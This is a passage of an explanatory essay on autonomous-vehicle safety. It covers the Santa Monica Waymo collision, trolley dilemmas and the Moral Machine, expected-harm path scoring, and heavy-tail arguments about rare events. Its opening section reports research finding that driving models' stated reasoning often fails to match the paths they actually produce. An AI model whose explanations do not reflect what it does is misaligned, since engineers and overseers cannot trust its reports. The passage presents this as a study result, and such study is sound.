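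The test covered ten models, four built for driving, three for robots and three for general use. Each model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck. It had to describe how it would steer and accelerate over the next five seconds, and then produce a path. Software sorted each description into four actions (steering and acceleration for the first three seconds, and the same for the last two) and compared them with the path.

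All four actions matched in 3 per cent of scenarios for the worst model and 50 per cent for the best. This measure is strict because one mismatch fails the whole scenario. On average, between 50 and 77 per cent of individual actions matched.

The researchers then tested whether each model's stated actions were better than its path. They used a simple model of how a vehicle moves to turn the stated actions into a second path, and scored both paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the human expert's. For eight of the ten models, the path based on the stated actions scored higher in between 60 and 86 per cent of the cases in which the two scores differed. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners in the test. Alpamayo 2 had the highest average score, 5.06, although its actions all matched its words in only 14 per cent of scenarios, and its stated actions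 scored higher only 38 per cent of the time.

Some driving models reason in words, but the text they write is probably not what makes them better at unusual scenes. Three of the four models that reason this way scored higher than all three that do not. But when the researchers removed the reasoning from those four, their average scores changed by no more than 0.16 points, and three of them improved slightly. Even when the researchers made the reasoning of the two Alpamayo models nonsensical, the paths remained mostly sensible. An engineer who reads "a child may follow, so I will slow down" therefore can't assume that the car will slow down.

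The test was limited because other road users did not react to the planned paths, and none of the general-purpose models was its maker's strongest. Describing driving in words also loses detail. When the researchers reduced the human expert's driving to the same short list of actions and rebuilt a path from it, that path scored only 5.93. The scenario categories do not include hidden pedestrians, so the results apply only indirectly to a child who may follow a ball.

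### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday, 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, based partly on the car's cameras and a school security camera. It was daylight and the road was dry. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane.

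The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, on the side away from the Waymo. She went round the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly, emerging from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still struck her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of the car's width from the left. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not need a trip to hospital. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services.

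The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. The published facts do not establish this, because a car that left the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph with ordinary acceleration. Police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

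Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo says the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

The stopping formula gives rough estimates if we assume that both drivers braked at 7 m/s². On that assumption, the modelled human began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. A car that hits someone at 6 mph while braking this hard is about half a metre short of stopping. If the Waymo took 0.5 seconds to react and the girl appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped in time from 16 mph, and the human, who reacted more slowly, from 13 mph. Waymo's comparison gives both drivers the same approach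 speed, so it measures only the benefit of faster reactions.

### Whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly

Koopman objects to the comparison in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that Waymo's model starts when the child becomes visible and leaves out the caution that the driver should already have shown. He writes that a child emerging from between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event, and that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to it. He told Axios that such a driver might have taken another route (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. All of these were signs that a child might run out, and they were visible before the girl was. On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether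 the car had used appropriate caution.

At 17 mph, the Waymo was already well below the speed limit, but it had only just turned a corner, and nothing published shows whether it was keeping its speed down because of the children or was still accelerating. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm.

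Research on human drivers supports Koopman's view that avoiding crashes takes more than fast reactions. In hazard perception tests, people watch filmed traffic and respond when they see danger developing. Experienced drivers generally respond sooner than novices, and in simulator studies that track eye movements, novices look less often towards places where someone could be hidden. Koopman told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. That comparison is weaker evidence, because older drivers differ from young ones in more than experience.

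These findings show that anticipation is a skill, but they don't show how fast a skilled driver would have gone on 24th Street. Graubohm and colleagues' observation about prudent drivers suggests that many would not have slowed to 13 mph. But Koopman's standard is a careful driver, and a typical driver may not meet it.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a reference driver model that could address the question. ReD can represent how a competent person anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, whereas Waymo's earlier model focused on when a person would react. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind ReD, and four of its seven authors work at Waymo. Waymo's announcement does not apply ReD to the Santa Monica collision. The NTSB still labels its account preliminary, and neither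 it nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion about whether the car should have been going more slowly.

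## Trolley-style dilemmas and how driving software weighs risk

In Santa Monica, a slower approach would have protected the girl at little risk to anyone else, but a dilemma case offers no such safe option. Philosophers have argued about such choices since 1967, when Philippa Foot introduced what became known as the trolley problem. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a version in which a runaway tram is heading for five people. A bystander can save them by pulling a switch that sends the tram down another track, where it will kill one person. The philosophical puzzle is to explain why most people accept pulling the switch but reject pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the tram, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

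In Goodall's driving version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel. Braking alone will not save the child, so the car must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger.

### When a car would face a real dilemma

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, requires an unavoidable collision, control over who is harmed, and certainty about the outcomes. Certainty covers two different things, so a real dilemma has four conditions:

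- No available path avoids harm.
- The software has correctly identified who is where.
- The car still has enough control to choose between paths.
- The result of each path is predictable.

Himmelreich argues that the first and third rarely occur together. At low speed, the car has time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might be fatal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, there is probably too little time to steer. If the collision is unavoidable because the car's systems have failed, the steering may have failed too. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) cites a counterexample from earlier work, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. This example is plausible, but the car would still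 need enough time and grip for the choice to matter.

The other two conditions are also hard to meet. Goodall gives the example of software that is 90 per cent confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead and estimates a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road. Multiplying the two gives a 63 per cent chance that someone will be in the way. The injuries are uncertain even when a crash is certain, and Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old.

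Nobody knows how often all four conditions hold. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* relays an argument that people drive about 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a dilemma that arose once in 12 billion miles would still happen about 1,000 times a year. Waymo's present fleet would meet one about every 60 years at that rate, but the rate is hypothetical. The philosophers in this debate argue from constructed examples, not from counts of real crashes. Crash records would also be hard to search for dilemmas, because a police report describes what happened and seldom what would have happened if the vehicle had taken another path.

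Neither of the two collisions described earlier was a trolley-style dilemma. In Tempe, the crash was avoidable and the software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. In Santa Monica, hard braking was the best action for everyone once the girl appeared.

Himmelreich does not think rarity alone makes dilemmas irrelevant. Over enough miles some will occur, and the car will do something whether or not its designers considered the situation.

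### The Moral Machine

The largest study of opinions about such cases is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It showed visitors cartoon scenes in which a self-driving car was about to kill one of two groups, and asked which group the car should spare. Each session had 13 scenes. Two scenes tested each of six characteristics (species, number of people, age, gender, fitness and social status), and one scene was random. The scenes also varied in whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

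The site collected 40 million responses in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, according to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*. Respondents most clearly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region. Respondents in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries had a weaker preference for the young, while those in Latin America and French-influenced countries had a stronger preference for women, the young and people of high status.

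The results depend heavily on forcing participants to choose a side. Hölzer describes a later study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that let people choose to treat both sides equally. The share who preferred to save the person of higher status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent. A recent book on regulating dilemmas reports that 81.6 per cent still preferred to save the larger group and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the book appears to have reversed the two figures. If he is right, even the seemingly obvious preference for saving more lives depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

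Many of the characteristics are also irrelevant to a real car. Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, notes that a car sees a crowd from the side, so the people in front hide those behind. A car could identify people with criminal records only if it had constant access to personal data about everyone nearby, because it could not look them up in the second before a crash. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, a review of experiments on the subject, concludes that the experiments are often fundamentally flawed because their scenarios lack real-world validity.

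The Moral Machine's creators asked the public because people who reject the way cars handle dilemmas may refuse to use them and lose the safety benefits. Earlier surveys by the same team found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own to protect the passengers. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts how a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, then retracted the statement after an outcry. In a survey by the AA, a British motoring organisation, however, a clear majority of those who could make a choice put themselves in danger. Survey answers may be a poor guide to what people would buy.

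Nyholm also describes the philosopher John Harris's objection that a society should settle matters of life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation, not by collecting gut reactions to cartoons. Himmelreich's related objection is that dilemmas address what one person thinks is right, while a society whose members disagree about morality needs a political compromise. Keeling replies that laws against theft and murder also rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. Moral argument is still useful for judging a compromise, because a popular compromise can be wrong. This is a good defence of moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that survey results should decide the matter. One of the Moral Machine researchers has said that the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to make policy.

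### What dilemmas can teach designers

Patrick Lin, one of the first philosophers to write about self-driving cars, values dilemmas because they expose assumptions. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) quotes him as saying that dilemmas raise the questions of "whether numbers matter" and "whether killing is worse than letting die". Lin adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

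Keeling's example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement illustrates Lin's point. If the self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill one person and save the crowd. Software that only minimised deaths would accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, which means that designers who tell a car simply to minimise harm have left something out. The case need not be realistic to show this. Keeling compares it to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist but helps to explain real ones.

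Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the analogy between trolleys and cars is weak. A bystander at a switch decides alone and on the spot, while companies, regulators and others decide in advance how a car will behave. Trolley cases also leave out legal and moral responsibility, but it may be fair for a reckless driver to bear more of the risk he created. Finally, driving software weighs risks rather than known outcomes, and Nyholm and Smids consider these two kinds of reasoning categorically different.

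Keeling replies to the last point that a decision under risk depends on both how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Dilemmas help with judging how bad an outcome would be, which data about probabilities cannot replace. He also argues that the difference between killing and letting die can still matter even if responsibility matters too. Nyholm has since taken a middle position, and now thinks the comparison is at least indirectly useful because working out where it fails shows what matters in real crashes.

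Himmelreich prefers to start with ordinary driving, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or turning left at a junction. These situations arise constantly, and one design choice affects every car that runs the software. In an article for general readers, Himmelreich writes, "Extreme situations are a distraction." The best reply is that ordinary situations raise some of the same questions in a less obvious form. A designer who sets a car's speed at crossings is weighing delay for passengers against danger to pedestrians. An extreme case can make that trade-off easier to see, but it can't establish how much weight the software should give to each.

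Roff's objection concerns how the software makes decisions. She expects self-driving cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting repeatedly on incomplete information. The software keeps a set of probabilities about the true state of the road, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step out, and updates them with each sensor reading. It then looks for the course of action with the highest expected total reward:

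r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Engineers set the rewards, for example by penalising collisions and hard braking. The car never makes the single, final choice that a trolley case describes. To teach it to make that choice, engineers would first have to specify the right answer, which philosophers have not agreed on, and then rehearse similar crashes hundreds or thousands of times.

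Roff is right that nobody could simply add a trolley rule to such a system. Keeling accepts a version of this point and calls it a decisive objection to algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. But someone still has to choose the system's rewards, and Roff considers that a moral choice. So she and Keeling mainly disagree about whether dilemmas help designers choose those rewards well.

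### "Slam on the brakes"

Engineers tend to give a simpler answer. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X division, who said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall explains that steering and braking share the tyres' limited grip. If the limit is 7 m/s² and a swerve uses 5 m/s² sideways, only √(7² − 5²), or about 4.9 m/s², is left for braking. The car then hits whatever is in its new path at a higher speed than if it had only braked. It may also skid and strike something side-on, which is much more dangerous for the people inside. According to figures Davnall cites, a 30 mph impact kills the driver in 3 per cent of frontal crashes and 25 per cent of side impacts.

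This argument is strongest at city speeds. Moving 2 metres sideways at 7 m/s² takes about 0.76 seconds. At 25 mph, the car travels 8.5 metres in that time, almost as far as the 8.9 metres it needs to stop once the brakes are on. At 70 mph, it travels 24 metres, compared with 70 metres to stop. These figures leave out the distance needed to straighten up, but they suggest that a car on a motorway can sometimes swerve around an obstacle when it can't stop in time. Swerving into an empty lane poses no dilemma, though.

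Davnall limits the conclusion to crashes involving one moving vehicle. Dilemmas are most plausible in cases such as a lorry crossing into the car's lane, where stopping does little to reduce the force of the collision and swerving may be the only way to save the passengers.

Others say that a car should drive so that it never gets into such a position. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, has published the argument that computing power is better spent on avoiding no-win situations than on resolving them. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld et al., 2017) argues that a car prepared for every unlikely event would be so cautious that many drivers would switch the system off or overtake dangerously. Graubohm and colleagues' street simulation, in which worst-case assumptions more than quadrupled the journey time, supports this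 view. Braking early is good advice, but designers still have to decide how early, which means trading safety against delay.

### Scoring paths by expected harm

Goodall proposes handling that trade-off with risk management, a method that engineers already use for nuclear reactors and floods. For each path the car could take, software lists the bad events that might follow and adds up their expected harm:

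expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of each event and s is its severity. The software compares the totals, along with benefits such as progress or a better view, and picks the best path.

Goodall takes an example from a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a large lorry that hides the traffic lights, and could move into the left lane to see them. The patent multiplies the severity of each risk by its probability to get a penalty. Being hit from behind in the left lane has a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 per cent, for a penalty of 3. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a severity of 100,000 but a probability of 0.001 per cent, for a penalty of 1. Four other items bring the total to 8. If the car needs to turn right at the lights, moving left would interfere with its route and add 50. The car should move only if seeing the lights is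 worth more than the total penalty. The values are illustrative, and Goodall notes that such a system may never have been deployed.

Scoring by expected harm avoids a weakness of strict priority rules. A car programmed to avoid other vehicles whenever it can might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escaping a likely collision, even if braking would lead to only a minor bump. An expected-harm score would favour braking because it also counts the harm in the other 99 per cent of cases. Investigators can also inspect the numbers behind the score after a crash and change them. This is harder with an end-to-end network, where training on rewards or recorded driving may leave similar trade-offs spread across the network.

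### Passing a cyclist

A car is coming up behind a cyclist while a steady stream of traffic approaches in the opposite lane. The gap between the cyclist and the oncoming cars is 4.5 metres, and the car is 2 metres wide, so passing would leave 2.5 metres to divide between the two sides. The car can also slow down, or wait behind the cyclist for a break in the traffic.

As an invented example, suppose that passing at 25 mph with 1 metre to spare would lead to 200 collisions with cyclists in a billion passes, and that 5 per cent would be fatal. The expected harm to cyclists is then 10 deaths per billion passes. Delay needs to be converted to the same unit. Goodall cites US government values of $13.30 for an hour of one person's time and $9.4 million for preventing a death, so delaying one passenger by one second on each pass counts the same as about 0.4 deaths per billion passes.

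| Path | Cyclist deaths | Deaths in oncoming cars | Delay, as deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 1 m from cyclist, 1.5 m from traffic | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 25 mph, 1.5 m from cyclist, 1 m from traffic | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 15 mph, 1.5 m from cyclist, 1 m from traffic | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Wait 15 seconds behind cyclist | 0.3 | 0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

All risk figures are per billion passes. The software would slow to 15 mph and leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space. If it expected a break in the traffic within about seven seconds, it would wait instead.

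On almost every pass, nobody gets hurt and the car never has to choose a victim, but its path still determines who bears the risk. At 25 mph, moving half a metre away from the cyclist saves six cyclists per billion passes but kills three more people in oncoming cars. Total deaths fall, but the people in those cars face four times the risk without having agreed to it. Slowing to 15 mph makes cyclists safer than either 25 mph path does and puts people in oncoming cars at no more risk than either, though the passenger's trip takes longer. Krügel suggests that automation is a chance to manage such risks more deliberately than impulsive human drivers do.

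Goodall finds the same issue in another patent, which describes a self-driving car between a large lorry and a small car on a motorway. The self-driving car moves away from the lorry and closer to the small car, because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes as a result. If poorer people tend to own smaller cars, they would bear more of the risk, although no engineer intended it.

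Minimising total harm can also penalise people for being careful. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A program that minimises harm would hit the one with the helmet. The same program could pass closer to cyclists who wear helmets every day. Lin and Keeling defend this kind of use of unrealistic dilemmas, to find faults in ordinary driving.

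Unequal risk can also come from the sensors. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are smaller, so a car could put them at greater risk even if its software valued everyone equally.

The formula also has limits, because governments use the $9.4 million figure to set priorities among small risks to unknown people. Paying that sum does not make it permissible to kill someone. Goodall suggests that the weight on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. The score would then barely change for the cyclist, but a near-certain death would count as much worse than many tiny risks that add up to the same total.

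### What official guidance says

In 2017, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry issued 20 guidelines for self-driving cars. According to FleetOwner, a trucking magazine, they require a car to accept damage to property rather than injury to people, and they prohibit any classification of people by personal characteristics in an unavoidable accident. This rules out most of the choices presented in the Moral Machine. The commission allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but held that engineers cannot standardise decisions in true dilemmas in advance.

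Germany wrote the core of this into its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when danger to life is unavoidable. A European Commission expert group moved closer to Goodall's approach in 2020. It recommended that a car's behaviour in a dilemma should follow from how it distributes risk in all its driving, and that designers should try to reduce the extra danger pedestrians and cyclists face.

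Giving all cyclists more room fits both sets of guidance, but giving older cyclists more room than younger ones is a harder case. An expected-harm score that included age would do this, because older cyclists are more likely to die if a car hits them. The German prohibition would stop software from considering age in an unavoidable crash, but it does not clearly settle whether software may consider age when planning an ordinary pass.

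## The argument that rare events decide how safe the car is

Dilemma cases are a very small part of the long tail. The wider argument for putting rare events first covers everything a car seldom meets, from a mattress to a police hand signal. It has four steps:

1. Human drivers very rarely kill anyone, so a car that matches them can almost never make a fatal mistake.
2. Engineers find the frequent faults in testing and fix them.
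3. Each remaining fault is too rare to show up in testing, but there are so many that together they occur often.
4. The car's safety therefore depends mainly on what it does in situations its makers have not seen.

Official figures support the claim about human drivers. Much of the argument depends on the remaining faults being as numerous as claimed, which is harder to check.

### How rarely human drivers kill

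NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, estimates that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of the year. That is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 98 million miles. The full-year rate may be higher, as it was in 2025, when the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths because some crashes kill more than one person.

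Someone who drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime would need about 160 lifetimes to cover 98 million miles. Koopman compares the risk of dying in a crash to the chance of winning the Powerball lottery's grand prize by buying three tickets for every mile driven.

Steven Shladover, an engineer who has studied transport automation for decades, measured human drivers' safety by the hours between crashes in *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* (Scientific American, early 2024). Americans have a fatal crash about once in 3.6 million hours of driving, or 411 years of nonstop driving. They have an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours, or seven years. Engineers call such a figure the mean time between failures. Shladover argues that complex software rarely runs this long between failures, especially in products that have to be affordable.

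Vance made a similar comparison using decisions in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022). If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, one death in 100 million miles means one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. By contrast, Vance writes, text-generation models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made unusually reliable still failed about once in 33,000 attempts. Vance attributes the gap to researchers usually judging models by their average performance, while safe driving depends on the worst case.

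Readers of *Humans are very reliable agents* objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, and that they can correct most mistakes with the next decision. This is a good objection to the figure of 10 billion, but a self-driving car still has to match human drivers' death rate per mile, however many decisions that takes. Another reader pointed out that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so matching an alert driver would be even harder.

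### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

Suppose that 10,000 kinds of event can each make a car fail, and that each kind occurs once in a billion miles. At its present mileage, Waymo's fleet would meet any particular kind about once in five years. But all the kinds together would occur once in 100,000 miles:

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

If engineers fix 100 of the 10,000 kinds of rare event, the car fails once in 101,010 miles instead of once in 100,000, which is 1 per cent fewer failures. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events make up a large share of the total.

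Fixing faults one at a time works much better if a few kinds of fault cause most failures. Suppose nine kinds each occur once in a million miles and 1,000 others each occur once in a billion. The car fails about once in 100,000 miles, and fixing the nine common kinds removes 90 per cent of the failures.

| Kinds fixed, most frequent first | Miles between failures: 10,000 equally rare kinds | Miles between failures: 9 common and 1,000 rare kinds |
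|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 9 | 100,090 | 1 million |
| 100 | 101,010 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 111,111 | 111 million |

Even with nine common kinds, progress slows sharply once engineers have fixed them, and the next 91 fixes improve the car by only 10 per cent. The last row is also hard to reach, because engineers have to find a fault before they can fix it, and each rare kind appears only once in a billion miles.

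Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, made the same comparison at a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers see each one about ten times and, with luck, engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testers see only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those extends the distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. He was less sure that the real world has such a tail, and titled one of his NASA slides "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

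One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things combine in many ways. If a scene has five features, such as weather and road layout, and each can take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations. But most of these cause no trouble, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to the number of faults. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, count a combination as an edge case only if it is rare and the system can't handle it without special design work.

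### How much driving it takes to find them

Koopman calculated in 2018 that a billion test miles would be about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Waymo would now cover that distance in five years, or in one year with the 20,000 cars it reportedly wants. But in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warn that companies change their software during a long test, so the early miles may be weak evidence of how safe the latest version is.

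A billion miles is also not enough to find every kind of rare event. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats the problem like drawing coupons at random until every type has turned up. By this method, if 10,000 kinds of event each occur once in a billion miles, cars would have to drive about 12 billion miles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing them all, which would take Waymo's present fleet about 60 years.

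Recordings of ordinary driving contain little information about rare dangers, so developers need far more data as events become rarer. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes this as a fundamental difficulty for learning systems. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because engineers have fewer failures to learn from.

Koopman and Wagner consider a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from that data. If there are many such events, the ones missing from the data could together happen more often than once in 100 million miles. The car could therefore pass every test and still kill more people than human drivers do. Koopman and Wagner propose that a company start with good evidence that its car is safe enough to deploy, then watch closely for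 near misses and correct their causes before anyone is hurt.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A company can estimate how much of the tail it has yet to see. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

probability that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of surprises in the log and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Suppose a company logs 1,000 surprises in 10 million miles, and 300 of them are each the only one of their kind. About 30 per cent of the next surprises will be of a new kind. Surprises occur once every 10,000 miles on average, so a new kind appears about once every 33,000 miles.

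This works because each surprise in the log can be compared with the other 999. 300 of them are the only one of their kind, so 30 per cent of the surprises would have been new to the rest of the log. The next surprise should be new about as often.

The algebra gives nearly the same result. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all surprises, the average value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. The average share of surprises that belong to unseen kinds is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Each term in the second sum has one extra factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for any rare kind.

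Engineers could use this estimate to find out whether they face a heavy tail. In both columns of the table, a car would log about 100 surprises in its first 10 million miles. With 10,000 equally rare kinds, about 99 of those surprises would be one-offs, and the engineers should expect nearly every future surprise to be of a new kind. With nine common kinds, only about ten would be one-offs. A robotaxi company could settle part of this dispute by publishing how many surprises its cars have logged and how many of those were one-offs.

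The result depends on what counts as one kind of event. Engineers who label both a mattress and a sofa "object in lane" have seen one kind twice, but if they use separate labels, they have seen two kinds once each. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much this matters with data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 1,533 recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 and 78 narrower categories, the share of thinly covered situations rose. With even finer categories, about 95 per cent of the activity fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure in records of 275 hospital admissions but did not test driving data. For a car, the most useful definition of a kind is probably all the events that a single fix would cover.

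The estimate also assumes that future surprises come from the same mix as past ones. This assumption fails when a fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow.

### Failures that affect a whole fleet

Average rates do not show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that cars running the same software have the same defects, and that one event can trigger a defect in many cars at once. Their examples include a blizzard, a clock change, Halloween costumes and a coordinated cyberattack. They compare such a failure to a "zero-day attack", in which hackers exploit a software flaw before the developers have time to fix it.

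Suppose a defect makes cars behave dangerously whenever they meet a certain trigger, and engineers need two days to fix it. If the fleet meets the trigger about once a week, the engineers will probably finish before the second encounter. If the trigger is a storm that reaches 500 cars within an hour, all 500 will behave dangerously before the engineers can fix the defect, even though the average rate of encounters could be the same in both cases.

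Human drivers also have more crashes in storms, but they don't all make the same mistake. However, an update can correct a fault in every car in a fleet far faster than anyone could retrain every human driver. Shared software is therefore most dangerous when many cars encounter the conditions that trigger a fault before engineers know about it.

### Everyday oddities and the limits of learning

Rare events can be mundane. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where parked cars line narrow one-way streets and a single stopped vehicle blocks the way. What a driver should do depends on why the vehicle has stopped. A gentle toot will usually move someone who is texting, but it is rude to someone helping a frail person out of a car. Turning off makes sense behind a rubbish truck, which will stop again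 within yards, but not behind a delivery van, which probably won't.

One morning Brooks found that roadworks had closed the only legal way out of his street, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. An empty car would have to either break the law too or wait while other empty cars queued behind it. Brooks expected thousands, perhaps millions, of neighbourhoods to have their own peculiarities.

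Brooks's examples make the long tail seem more plausible, because residents would find each of these events unremarkable. But most of them would leave a car stuck or annoy other drivers rather than injure anyone, so they are better evidence that rare events limit a car's usefulness than that they decide its safety.

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2016 interview, which he quoted again in August 2023, that rare events are especially likely to cause failures because learning systems can't reason as people can about events unlike their training data. A person who has seldom seen a parade can still recognize that there are a lot of people and decide to wait, but a learning system may be confused because the crowd doesn't match its examples of individual pedestrians. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus concluded that more data would not solve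 the problem because "there's always something new", but he conceded that rain and snow, two of his examples from 2016, had become less of a problem.

### Which forecasts driverless services have overtaken

Several of these writers also predicted how soon driverless cars would arrive, or judged how far they had come.

| Date | Author | Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Brooks | Driverless cars are a very long way off, especially with nobody inside | Overtaken in the cities where Waymo operates |
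| 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis will not serve 50 major US cities before 2028 | Likely to hold |
| 2022 | Vance | Self-driving cars seem stuck in testing | Overtaken |
| 2023 | Marcus | No car is truly self-driving, because all rely on human help | Cars drive themselves, but remote staff still help |
| 2026 | Koopman | Handling enough edge cases to accept the remaining risk is easily a decade away | Open |

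Waymo was operating commercially in six US cities in February 2026 and planned to add a dozen more, plus London, according to Ars Technica's *What if riders don't close a robotaxi door after a ride?* (2026). Brooks's test originally counted only taxis that needed no human help. In mid-2026 he relaxed it to include services with remote operators, because "the world has changed out from under me".

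Most of the failed forecasts assumed that a company would have to solve the long tail before removing the driver. Waymo removed the driver and kept remote assistance for situations the software can't resolve. Koopman regards this as an admission that the industry can't train its cars for every edge case. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) now expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure of success. The spread of driverless taxis disproves the claim that edge cases would keep them off the road, but it can't show how much of the harm these taxis cause comes from rare events.

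### Whether rare events are also deadly

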